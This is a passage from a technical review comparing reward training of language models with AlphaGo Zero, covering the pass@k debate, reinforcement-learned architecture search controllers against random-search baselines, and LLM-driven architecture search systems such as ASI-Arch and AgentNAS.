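In reward training for a language model, written reasoning replaces the tree search, and a checking program replaces the game's result. As in Go, training changes the weights to reflect what the model discovered while exploring. Training can also change how a language model explores, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search was fixed code, a limitation emphasised in the agency argument.

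Language models usually get a weaker training signal, though. AlphaGo Zero had a target for every move, even in games it lost. The common method for language models applies one score to the whole attempt, including both good and bad steps. Self-play also always produces a winner, while a language model may fail every attempt at a hard problem.

Yue and colleagues also point out that AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights, whereas a language model can write so many different texts that random exploration would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this by making sensible attempts likely. It also keeps exploration close to what the model would already write, because text far from that is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

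### The dispute over pass@k

In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether reward training adds ability or only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already reach. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the success rate on the first to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, so pass@1 improves from 16% to 45%. With 16 attempts, the original model almost always solves the first problem (1 − 0.7^16 ≈ 99.7%) and has a 28% chance of solving the second (1 − 0.98^16). Its pass@16 is therefore about 64%, while the trained model's cannot exceed 50% because it never solves the second problem.

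Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on hard math problems. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Pass@1, practised problems | Pass@256, practised problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
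| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16.4 points on the practised problems but by only 3.2 on new ones, so most of the later gain did not transfer. A model given 256 attempts might guess the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a school mathematics set. It had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

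The main reply came from ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model for thousands of steps, with measures to keep its answers varied. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reply as the claim that original models catch up with reward-trained ones only in fields their earlier training covered well, and that reward training can substantially extend reasoning elsewhere.

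Wu and colleagues tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring task, a ProRL model got 96% of questions right at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the original, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts tested. Across about 3,400 questions, the later ProRL model solved 48 that the original never had, but failed on 175 that the original had solved at least once. Longer training therefore let the model solve some new questions, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

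Part of that loss may come from making too few attempts in training. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that ProRL stalled after about 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem, and that progress resumed when they raised the number to 512. An update can take probability away from correct answers that did not appear among the attempts, and a larger sample misses fewer of them. Zhou (2026) explains in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* why rare correct answers are especially at risk. Most groups of attempts at a hard problem contain no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same weights and make the model's answers less varied, so a rare solution can disappear before training has reinforced it.

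A little outside help can reverse the result. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ordinary reward training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. The researchers then ran three rounds in which the model first studied a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, which raised pass@256 to 9.8 points above the original model's. This is harder to do in research, where nobody may have a solution yet for the model to study.

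### Combining skills the model already has

Some experiments show that reward training can do more than rearrange answers a model already knows. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C from the training set, but the model still learned to use it. The original model could write such expressions but very rarely applied them to the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget.

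*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that a model began to solve a task that had been beyond it once its training mixture included simpler versions. The researchers suggest that the model had learned useful sequences of actions and could now search among those, a far smaller space than all possible sequences of tokens.

This has limits. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a model that learned to write simulations of colliding objects. Its success rate stayed near zero until it jumped to about 70% around step 200. The skill carried over to harder variants, with diminishing gains, but success on qualitatively new kinds of motion remained near zero.

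Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the two sides of the dispute studied models that started with different abilities. If a model sometimes produces a complete solution, reward training makes that solution more common. If it has all the necessary skills but rarely combines them, training can teach it to do so, provided that some attempts succeed. If a skill is missing, training stalls. In Qu's tests on artificial tasks, models that could carry out every step reliably still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of demonstrations was enough to produce large gains. For a plan like Greenblatt's, the range of difficulty among the small research tasks therefore matters as much as their number.

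### Agents that act and get feedback

Research involves acting repeatedly and getting feedback each time, so results for agents are more relevant than results for single answers. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a small collection of texts. The hardest questions needed two searches, the second of which depended on what the first had found. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the original solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the original missed and missed one that the original solved, a difference too small to rule out chance. The improvement came mainly from using the retrieved information better, and much less from choosing better searches. In research, that is closer to interpreting results than to choosing experiments.

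A larger study supports the same conclusion. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts grew, unlike in single-answer mathematics. The researchers then put both versions in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, the figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained agents were better at recovering from mistakes, and their lead shrank or vanished when they had few turns to recover.

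This is almost the reverse of AlphaGo Zero, whose network became much better at choosing a single move. The difference in feedback is a plausible reason. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded each action in the frozen-lake game according to its exact value, the weakness with few turns largely went away. Nobody can calculate such values for most real tasks. If each turn were an expensive experiment, an agent trained only on the final result might learn to rescue a failing project without getting better at choosing the first experiment.

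### What differs in research

The most obvious difference is how much compute each attempt takes. AlphaGo Zero knew the rules of Go exactly, so it could run 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. No comparable rules give the loss that a new architecture will reach, so someone has to train the network to find out. At the 45 GPU-hours per run that Lin and colleagues estimated, 512 attempts at one problem would take about 23,000 GPU-hours, and one run for every game AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days would take 220 million. Research on small models takes less compute, but Jones still needed about 500 GPU-hours of training for his Hex study, whose networks were tiny by modern standards.

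Research results are also noisy. The rules of Go settle who won, yet DeepMind made each new network play 400 games against the current best and replaced the old one only if the new one won more than 55%. Between equal players, luck typically moves the win rate over 400 games by about 2.5 percentage points, so the 5-point margin is two standard errors. Suppose a new architecture improves results by half the usual variation between training runs of the same design. Establishing that improvement to the same standard would take about 32 runs of each design, or 2,880 GPU-hours at Lin and colleagues' figure. Reward training can tolerate some noise because luck averages out over many proposals, but with few proposals it will often reinforce the lucky ones.

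Finally, research has no fixed set of moves. A Go player can pass or place a stone on one of at most 361 points, and AlphaGo Zero received a list of the legal moves in every position. DeepMind also added random noise to the network's suggestions at the start of each search, so that the program might try any legal move. A research proposal can be any program, measurement or question, and nobody can list the alternatives. Pretraining makes the choice manageable by directing a model towards sensible ideas, but reward training can narrow the range further through mode collapse, and it cannot reward a good idea that the model never proposes.

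## The 2016 architecture search controller and its comparison with random search

Architecture search avoids the last of these difficulties because its designers give the program a fixed list of choices, much like the legal moves in Go. It is also where researchers first tried on a large scale to teach a network to design things by rewarding it for results. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016), both at Google Brain, trained a small network called the controller to write designs for other networks. White and colleagues credit them with starting the modern revival of architecture search.

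### How the controller learned

The controller was a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary, its hidden state, between steps. It had two layers of 35 units. It designed image classifiers whose layers use filters, small pattern detectors that slide across an image. For each layer, it chose the filters' height (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), width (the same options) and number (24, 36, 48 or 64). It drew each choice at random from the probabilities it assigned to the options, and that choice became the input to the next step. It also chose which earlier layers would feed directly into each new one. Even without these extra connections, there are 64 possible layers and about 10^27 possible 15-layer networks.

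A program then built the network and trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The reward was the cube of the network's best accuracy on 5,000 other images during the last five epochs. Cubing makes the same gain in accuracy add more to the reward when accuracy is already high. Going from 94% to 95% adds 0.027, while going from 50% to 51% adds less than 0.008.

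Zoph and Le updated the controller's weights, θ, with REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992. For a batch of m architectures, each made up of T choices, the rule moves the weights in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇θ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) × (Rₖ − b)

Here aₜ is the choice at step t, and P is the probability the controller gave it, given the earlier choices. The gradient ∇θ log P is the direction in which changing the weights increases that probability fastest. Rₖ is the reward of architecture k, and b is a moving average of earlier rewards. Suppose b is 0.729, which corresponds to 90% accuracy, and a new network reaches 92%. Its reward is 0.779, so the update makes every choice in its design slightly more probable, in proportion to the difference of 0.05. If the network reached only 88%, the update would make those choices less probable. Reward training for language models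 works in much the same way, but uses the mean reward of a group of attempts instead of the moving average.

The update rule doesn't separate the choices that helped from those that didn't. Adam and Lorraine (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* that if 3 × 3 filters in the first layer make a network accurate, the update also favours every other choice in that network. This undeserved credit averages out only over many networks, and the controller was trained on only 12,800. It also lacked the separate target that AlphaGo Zero had for every move.

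### What it found

Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs. White and colleagues say the search took two weeks. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up that Le co-wrote, gives 28 days, which would be 22,400 GPU-days.

The controller's best 15-layer network had a test error of 5.50%. When the researchers also let it choose the filters' step size, the larger set of options led to a slightly worse network, with an error of 6.01%. The lowest error rates depended more on the researchers' own choices. They inserted two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at depths they had picked, and asked the controller to design 13 blocks of three layers each. The resulting network had an error of 4.47%, which fell to 3.65% when they added 40 filters to every layer. A similar network designed by humans had reached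 3.74%, and a more efficient version of it, using a technique that Zoph and Le had left out, had reached 3.46%.

In a second experiment, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that updates a recurrent network's memory at each step. The network's task was to predict words in Penn Treebank, a small text collection. The controller tested 15,000 of about 6 × 10^16 possible cells. The best achieved a perplexity of 62.4, compared with the previous record of 66.0. A perplexity of 62.4 means that the uncertainty about each word was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 62.4 equally likely words.

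The cell also worked well on other tasks. It needed 1.228 bits per character to predict text one character at a time, while the LSTM, the standard human-designed cell, needed 1.243 in a network of the same size. When Zoph and Le replaced the LSTM in Google's translation system with the new cell, the system's score rose by 0.5 BLEU points (a measure of overlap with human translations), even though engineers had tuned its settings for the LSTM. These results are good evidence that the design was not merely fitted to one dataset. But the tests used only the finished cell, so they provide little evidence about how well the controller searches.

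Better training of the old cell later produced a larger gain than the new cell had. In figures collected by Li and Talwalkar (2019) in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, an LSTM with improved regularisation (measures that keep a network from memorising its training data) had a perplexity of 57.3, compared with 64.0 for a network of about the same size with the controller's cell. The same measures might have helped the new cell too, but a researcher with good taste might have worked on regularisation first. The controller could not do this because it could choose only the parts of a cell.

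### The first comparisons with random search

The controller's weights started as small random numbers, so its first designs were close to uniform random draws. Testing the controller against random search on an equal budget therefore also compares it with itself before reward training.

Zoph and Le compared the controller with random search on Penn Treebank, checking the best cells each method had found so far after every 400 cells. The controller's best cell was better than random search's best, and the average of its top cells was much better. So reward had taught the controller something about which cells work, at least on this problem.

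The advantage was smaller in the follow-up, which introduced the NASNet search space. In this space, the controller designed two small blocks, or cells, which were repeated throughout the network in a fixed pattern. After equal numbers of trials, the controller's best network was more than one percentage point more accurate than the best one from random search, with each network trained for only 20 epochs. Zoph and colleagues still described random search as only slightly worse and hard to beat, partly, they thought, because their search space was "well-constructed".

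### Evolution under the same conditions

Another Google Brain team asked whether the controller's advantage required a trained network. Their paper, *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, compares evolution, the reward-trained controller and random search in the NASNet space. All three methods used the same code to build, train and score networks. The researchers first tuned evolution by trying five settings and the controller by trying eight learning rates. They then ran each of the three methods five times. Each run tested 20,000 networks and took about a week on 450 GPUs.

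Evolution and the controller both beat random search. Evolution improved faster at first, reaching half of its eventual accuracy in roughly half the time, but the two ended about equally accurate. When the researchers enlarged the best designs and trained them fully, the evolved ones needed fewer operations for similar accuracy. In smaller experiments with other datasets and search spaces, evolution did as well as the controller or better, with its clearest lead in the largest space.

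The researchers describe evolution as "random search plus selection", and it retains only a population of 100 designs from earlier trials. A controller that had learned useful general principles about architecture should have been able to beat evolution, particularly in a large search space. The researchers acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the controller.

The researchers did find one general principle, but they found it by inspecting the evolved networks themselves. The surviving designs had unusually many connections into the output of each cell. The researchers then trained networks with different numbers of these connections and confirmed that having more improved accuracy, as human designers had already found.

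### Stronger random baselines

*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced ENAS, a faster method that trains a similar controller but has all candidate networks share one set of weights. Each candidate then needs almost no training of its own, so a search takes about one GPU-day instead of thousands. To check that the controller mattered, the ENAS team drew one random architecture from each search space. The random recurrent cell had a perplexity of 81.2, compared with 55.8 for the cell ENAS found. In the two CIFAR-10 search spaces, the random networks had error rates of 5.86% and 6.77%, compared with 4.23% and 3.54% for the ENAS networks. The team concluded that training the controller was crucial, but one draw per space is a very weak baseline.

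Li and Talwalkar tested random search more fairly. They trained many random architectures for one epoch each, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and kept repeating this up to 300 epochs. This method could test more than 300 recurrent cells in two GPU-days. The best cell had a perplexity of 56.4 on Penn Treebank, almost the same as the 56.3 they list as the published result for ENAS. They could not reproduce the ENAS figure, and another team got 58.6 when it retrained the ENAS cell.

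Li and Talwalkar also combined random search with shared weights, which scored 55.5. The published score for DARTS, a leading method that blends all the options and gradually shifts weight to the most useful ones, was 55.7. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their search with different random seeds, it scored a worse 56.5, so their two runs differed by more than the first run differed from DARTS. On CIFAR-10, DARTS did slightly better, with an average error of 2.76% against 2.85% for random search with shared weights.

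Short training runs also gave misleading rankings. Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS four times and trained the resulting networks for 100 epochs, then for 600. The best network at 100 epochs was the worst at 600, so rewarding a controller after short runs would train it to produce the wrong design.

They checked 12 architecture-search papers published at major conferences since 2018, and none supplied everything needed to reproduce its result exactly. They suggested that researchers report how much more computing random search would need to match a new method. That figure would directly measure the value of a proposer. Jaffe and Sherburn use a similar measure, with human experts as the reference instead of random search.

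Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, compared search methods with an even simpler baseline. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds and trained the architecture it selected. For each run, they also trained one randomly drawn architecture for just as long. The methods included NAO, which learns to predict an architecture's performance. Lower perplexity and higher accuracy are better.

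| Method | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 96.79 ± 0.11 |
| DARTS | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 96.62 ± 0.23 |
| NAO | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 96.86 ± 0.17 |
| One random architecture | 60.13 ± 0.65 | 96.44 ± 0.19 |

On Penn Treebank, neither ENAS nor DARTS was distinguishable from a random draw, and NAO was worse. The best cell came from the random draws. On CIFAR-10, ENAS and NAO beat a random draw by less than half a percentage point. These results are damaging to the search methods because a single random draw is a much weaker baseline than random search with the same computing time.

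### Poor feedback and poor memory

Some of ENAS's poor performance came from its shared weights rather than from reward training. Yu and colleagues tested ENAS on a published table that lists the accuracy of 423,624 small image networks. With shared weights, the best network from ten runs ranked 96,939th. When they instead rewarded the controller with the true accuracies from the table, its best network ranked 4,610th, in the top 1.1%. Shared weights had given the controller bad feedback, since the ranking they produced had a correlation of only 0.195 with the true ranking.

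The controller's chance of beating random search rose from 7% to 90% by the researchers' measure. The reported chances match the formula (1 − r/N)^10, where r is the rank of the best network and N is the size of the table, which gives the probability that ten random draws would all do worse. Ten draws is an easy standard for a controller that looks up many networks while it learns. About 64 random draws would have an even chance of finding a network ranked 4,610th or better. So accurate rewards clearly improved the controller, but the test doesn't show that it used its trials more efficiently than random search would have.

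Adam and Lorraine found a more basic weakness in a trained ENAS controller. Its hidden state was the same after it generated each of 100 different recurrent cells, so the probabilities at each step hardly depended on the earlier choices. Such a controller can learn that an operation usually works well in the third position, but not that it works well there only after a certain choice in the second. Much of the skill in designing a network is in finding choices that work well together.

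"Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques" (2019) showed that the controller in ENAS, a later search method, could be made to keep track of its choices by also training it to reconstruct earlier designs, but it did not show that the controller's new designs were better. The 2016 controller had the same general form, but its rewards came from fully trained networks rather than networks with shared weights, so it may have learned more.

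Controllers did sometimes beat random search convincingly. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compared 20 designs from a trained controller with 20 random ones, all for networks that label every pixel of an image. The controller's designs reliably scored higher, and the advantage remained after longer training.

### The taste in the search space

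Random search did so well largely because people had already used their experience to remove most of the bad options. In the NASNet space, Zoph and colleagues fixed the network's overall plan and the points where it would shrink the image. They let the controller choose from 13 operations, which they picked because they were common in published image networks.

The formula for the chance of at least one success shows how much the choice of search space matters. If one network in a million is good, a random search needs about 690,000 trials for an even chance of finding one. If the designers of the space exclude enough bad networks that one in ten of the rest is good, it needs seven. Someone who sees only the search might credit the program with the designers' skill.

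*On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019) tested whether random search's results depend on the search space. The researchers trained about 100 networks from each of several spaces on ImageNet, a large image collection, then simulated random search in the spaces that earlier architecture-search projects had used. Random search did better in some spaces than in others, although the method of choosing architectures was the same. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) likewise attributes random search's good record to the use of spaces already known to contain many good architectures.

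A narrow space also makes real skill harder to detect. If nearly all the options are equally good, even a perfect judge can do little better than chance. The ten random cells Yu and colleagues trained on Penn Treebank varied less than the cells DARTS chose in its ten runs. A tie with random search in such a space is weak evidence against a proposer. The table of 423,624 networks is a better test because there was more to gain. Its networks averaged 90.93% accuracy, and the best reached 95.06%. ENAS with shared weights averaged 91.83%.

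Harder problems may also leave more room for judgement. *NASTransfer* (2020) found that random architectures were again a very strong baseline, but that their accuracy varied more on larger and more diverse datasets. It concluded that the design of the search space mattered less on those datasets, and that random choice was less competitive. Most of the early comparisons used CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank, which are both small.

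### Controllers that started from nothing

These controls are evidence about small networks that started with no prior knowledge. The 2016 controller treated a filter width of 3 as an arbitrary label, no more related to 5 than to 7, and had to learn from 12,800 rewards what is already in textbooks. A language model pretrained on those textbooks may need far fewer rewards to learn something useful, and it can combine ideas that aren't on a fixed list of options. The failures of ENAS therefore don't imply that reward training would fail with a language model.

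The usual procedure also gave a controller no chance to accumulate experience across tasks. Wong (2017) observed in *Transfer Learning to Learn with Multitask Neural Model Search* that researchers had to run the whole search from scratch for each new task. Training a controller on one problem does little to make it learn anything that holds for others.

In *Transfer Learning with Neural AutoML*, Wong, Houlsby and colleagues (2018) trained one controller on eight text-classification tasks and then moved it to 13 new ones. For each task it made twelve choices, including the number of layers, the learning rate and the word embeddings (tables that turn words into numbers). They counted how many trials it needed to match the best results of a long random search. On a spam-detection task, random search took 4,815 trials, a controller without pretraining took 3,390 and the pretrained one took 70.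 The pretrained controller was the fastest on 12 of the 13 tasks, and on nine of them it was at least ten times as fast.

The experienced controller's proposals were already much better at the start on most tasks, before it had received many results. This is the clearest sign of a learned search shortcut in any of these experiments, and it came from training on several problems. The controller had also learned more than one good recipe. It did better on eight tasks, and worse on two, than a single successful design reused on every new task.

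The new tasks closely resembled the old ones, however, except that one used Spanish film reviews, while the training tasks had all been in English. For the first 1,500 trials on that task, the controller chose English word embeddings, and it switched to Spanish ones only at around the 2,000th. It could not read the reviews or a description of the task, so it could adapt to the language only through trial and error.

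## ASI-Arch and other searches that leave the language model unchanged

Language models have been trained on papers whose lessons the early controllers had to rediscover by trial and error. A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University used language models to build ASI-Arch, a system that proposes, tests and analyses neural architectures without human help. Their paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), compared ASI-Arch's designs to move 37, AlphaGo's most famous surprise against Lee Sedol, and called the system the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research.

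Training made AlphaGo's networks stronger by changing their weights, but ASI-Arch does not change the weights of its language models. Any judgement the system shows must therefore come from what the models learned earlier, mostly in pretraining, or from notes kept during the run. The same is true of several systems from 2026 that divide the work between a language model and a conventional program in other ways. These systems show how much judgement a model can bring without training on its own results, but not what such training would add.

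### How ASI-Arch proposes and tests a design

ASI-Arch worked on linear attention. An ordinary transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. A linear-attention network updates a fixed-size memory at each token, so the work only doubles. The hard part is deciding what to keep. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a human-designed network that uses its memory to predict each new piece of information and then stores a correction for the error. Gated DeltaNet adds learned gates that let old information fade.

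Each round draws on the 50 highest-scoring designs so far. The program picks one of the top ten at random as a parent and four of the others as examples. A language model reads summaries of all five, explains its proposed change and writes the code. Another model compares the explanation with the five most similar earlier ones and sends the proposal back if it is only a variation on existing work. The system also checks that the code doesn't give the network access to the words it is supposed to predict.

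An agent then trains the network. If the program crashes, the agent gets the error log and has to fix the code, so that a programming mistake doesn't rule out a promising idea. Next, an analyst model compares the results with those of the parent and of other designs made from the same parent, to work out which change affected the results. It then searches a library drawn from nearly 100 papers on linear attention for lessons relevant to the weaknesses it found. The analysis and the lessons go into a database for later rounds.

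A fitness score determines which designs enter the top 50:

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement in benchmark score) + judge's rating]

Both improvements are measured against DeltaNet, and σ is an S-shaped function that magnifies small differences and flattens large ones. The judge, another language model, rates the design on its novelty, complexity, efficiency and results, using a scale where DeltaNet gets 5 and Gated DeltaNet 10. The system then converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1. Liu, Nan and colleagues included the rating to discourage reward hacking. But it means a third of the score depends on a language model's opinion of the idea, and that model may well favour gates because it was told to put a gated network at the top of the scale.

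### From 1,773 designs to five

The search began with very small networks and moved the survivors to larger ones.

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 |
| First check | 340 million | 1 billion | about 400 |
| Final check | 340 million | 15 billion | 5 |

Of the 1,773 small networks, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. The team removed designs that were too large or complicated, trained about 400 of the rest at the larger size, and called 106 of them state of the art. Exploration and the first check took about 10,000 GPU-hours each.

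The best of the five finalists, PathGateFusionNet, sends information along several parallel paths, some short-range and some long-range, and learns how much weight to give each. It averaged 48.51% on eight language tests, 1.97 points above DeltaNet's 46.54%. Mamba2, a human-designed network of a different type, averaged 47.84%, 1.30 points above DeltaNet.

About half of ASI-Arch's gain comes from one test, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. DeltaNet scored 52.23% on it, while all the other networks scored between 58% and 61%. On the remaining seven tests, PathGateFusionNet led DeltaNet by an average of 1.07 points and Mamba2 led it by 0.49. Gated DeltaNet, which was meant to improve on DeltaNet, averaged slightly below it.

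The comparison also gave each network the same amount of text rather than the same amount of computing. The finalists' extra paths take computing time, but the team had not written optimised code for the new designs and did not compare speeds.

### The best of 1,773 equally good designs

The winners may simply have been lucky. Suppose all 1,773 designs were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, for example through each network's random starting weights. If these chance differences follow a normal distribution, each design has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of scoring at least 3.4 standard deviations above the average. The best of the 1,773 scores will typically be about that high, even though the winning design is no better than the rest.

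In the exploration stage, ASI-Arch tested each small network on only 500 questions from each benchmark. A score of about 37% across seven such sets has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points, so luck in the choice of questions alone could put the best design 3.4 standard deviations, or 2.8 points, above the average. That figure may be too high because designs that answer the same questions share some of the luck, but variation between training runs adds to the error. One of the best small designs, HyenaMAFR, led DeltaNet by 4.5 points.

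In the published scores, little of the designs' small-scale advantage carried over to the larger size. HyenaMAFR led Gated DeltaNet by 4.1 points at the small size and by 1.3 at the larger one. Ten designs with some of the highest small-scale benchmark scores led Gated DeltaNet by an average of about 1.4 points at the larger size, almost exactly the average for all 106 designs. Small-scale benchmark scores were therefore almost useless for picking the best of the surviving designs.

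Retraining the designs at a larger size solves part of the problem, because a design that was lucky the first time is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. Choosing 106 of about 400 by their new scores favors lucky designs again, to some extent. But if the 106 were only the lucky members of a group no better than Gated DeltaNet, most should have beaten it narrowly, and more than 70 beat it by over a point. The comparison still depends on the baseline's training run, because an unlucky run would have made the whole group look better.

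The final check is the most convincing. All five finalists, trained again on much more text, beat all three human-designed networks on average, and their mean lead over Mamba2 was 0.47 points. This is fair evidence that ASI-Arch found slight improvements, but not strong evidence of their size, because the paper reports no repeated training runs for the finalists.

The ASI-Arch team published its code and designs, so other laboratories could retrain the networks. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), a later project on the same type of network, compared its best design with three human-designed networks but none of ASI-Arch's.

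### Whether ASI-Arch improved with experience

Liu, Nan and colleagues plotted the number of state-of-the-art designs against the computing time used, found a nearly straight line and called it a scaling law for scientific discovery. But we would expect a straight line from any proposer with a constant success rate. If the notes had been making ASI-Arch a better researcher, the line should have curved upwards. The average results of the top 50 designs kept improving, but they would also improve under random search, because the top 50 were drawn from a growing collection.

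To find out where good ideas came from, the team asked a language model to trace each component of each design to the library of human papers, the system's analysis of its own experiments, or an original idea from the proposer. In the best designs, 44.8% of components came from analysis, compared with 37.7% in the others. Original ideas accounted for 6.6% of components in the best designs and 10.4% in the others. The library was the largest source for both.

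The team took this as proof that breakthroughs require a system to learn from its own results. The difference supports that view, but it is a correlation based on one model's guesses about another model's sources. Designs late in the run could draw on more analysis and also had better parents, which might explain the difference. A proper test would rerun the search without the analysis, which the team did not do because each run was so expensive.

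The designs were fairly conventional. ASI-Arch's designs relied heavily on gates and convolutions, which are common in published networks, and the best designs used a narrower range of components than the rest. This is consistent with the models having absorbed their taste from the literature. It isn't evidence of bad taste, because human researchers also make most of their progress by refining proven techniques.

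### Letting the model draw the search space

In the early architecture searches, people removed most of the bad options in advance. In Jeong and colleagues' AgentNAS, the language model does this instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first proposes up to 160 architectures and receives a leaderboard of results after each round. It then turns the best one into a template with up to 20 slots and up to eight interchangeable modules for each. Finally, a conventional evolutionary search tries up to 160 combinations of modules.

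This separation allows a test with equal budgets. In one version, the model designed networks freely for 160 trials. In another, the system built a template around a standard published network and ran an evolutionary search over it for 160 trials. The table gives test errors in per cent for the five tasks where both versions ran.

| Task | Standard network | Model's first design | Model after 160 trials | Evolution after 160 trials |
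|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 71.65 | 77.32 | 45.08 | 53.51 |
| NinaPro | 7.13 | 13.81 | 8.35 | 6.68 |
| Language | 7.40 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 3.35 |
| CIFARTile | 52.87 | 69.64 | 11.20 | 21.99 |
| Chesseract | 40.65 | 44.57 | 33.84 | 40.19 |

The language model won on four of the five tasks, some by a wide margin. But on four of the five, its first working design was worse than the standard network. That design came from a batch of up to eight, so it may not have been the one the model would have ranked highest, but the good results clearly depended on feedback from the trials. On Language, the first design was excellent, and after 160 trials the system selected one that had done better on the validation data but did worse on the test.

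Better training settings explain only a small part of the improvement. When Jeong and colleagues kept the first design for CIFARTile and let the model adjust only the settings over 160 trials, the error fell from 69.64% to 57.23%, still far above 11.20%.

The language model's templates were valuable too. Within them, random search did about as well as evolution, and each won on three of six tasks. Random search reached an error of 11.28% on CIFARTile after 160 trials in these templates, compared with 69.10% after 1,000 trials in a much more general space that other researchers had defined. The language model had supplied the kind of judgement that human designers used to create the NASNet space.

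The most striking result, on Spherical, again shrank in repeated runs. Over ten runs, evolution lowered the average error only from 47.42% to 45.21%, about a third of the drop in the main run. Evolution reliably improved the model's design on three of the six tasks the team repeated. In several cases, switching to evolution once the model's designs stopped improving worked better than getting more proposals from the model with the same total budget.

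A template can also be too narrow. For a fluid-flow problem, every alternative Sonnet offered for the most important layers kept the same basic operation, so the evolutionary search could not try a different one. Claude Opus 4.6 included a simpler operation in its template, and the search selected it.

### A preference for familiar patterns

If language models repeat what they have read, a program that relies less on their judgement might do better. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a system called LLMasTool, which represents a network as a tree of modules and collects more than 1,400 modules from public code libraries. At each step, the program chooses what kind of change to make and often where to make it. A language model, usually the small Qwen3-8B, fills in the remaining details, such as a module's settings.

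In one experiment, the search could only change a design by replacing one module with another. Each version of the search produced 100 designs, which the team trained for one pass through an image dataset. When the language model chose which module to replace and picked the replacement from eight random candidates, the best accuracy was 29.98%. When the program chose the module to replace at random and the model chose only the replacement, the best accuracy was 34.34%. When the program made both choices at random, it was 35.58%. In this equal-budget test, random choices therefore led to a better design than the language model's choices did.

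Using a larger model did not help. With the full system, the best accuracy was 41.26% with a model of four billion parameters, 40.78% with eight billion and 39.97% with 32 billion. Yoshimura and colleagues suggest that larger models may remember their training data more faithfully and so have stronger habits, but the differences are small enough to be chance, especially as the team describes the process as "highly stochastic and noisy". Removing the prompts that left the model little to decide lowered accuracy by four to six points at every size, which is less likely to be chance.

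Random choice benefited greatly from human judgment in this experiment, because people had already judged every module in the library worth publishing. Training for a single pass is also unusual, and might favour different designs from those favoured in the literature. But letting the model write code freely also did poorly with 100 passes, reaching 74.96% compared with 81.72% for the program-guided search.

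These results seem to contradict those from AgentNAS, where a language model beat evolution on most tasks. The difference may be partly because Sonnet is a much more capable model. Timing probably matters too. In both projects, the language model's ideas produced rapid gains at first and then stalled, while Yoshimura and colleagues found that the search started slowly but finished better when prompts left less to the model. We would expect this pattern from a model that started with broad knowledge but learned little during the search.

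### Choosing which design to build on

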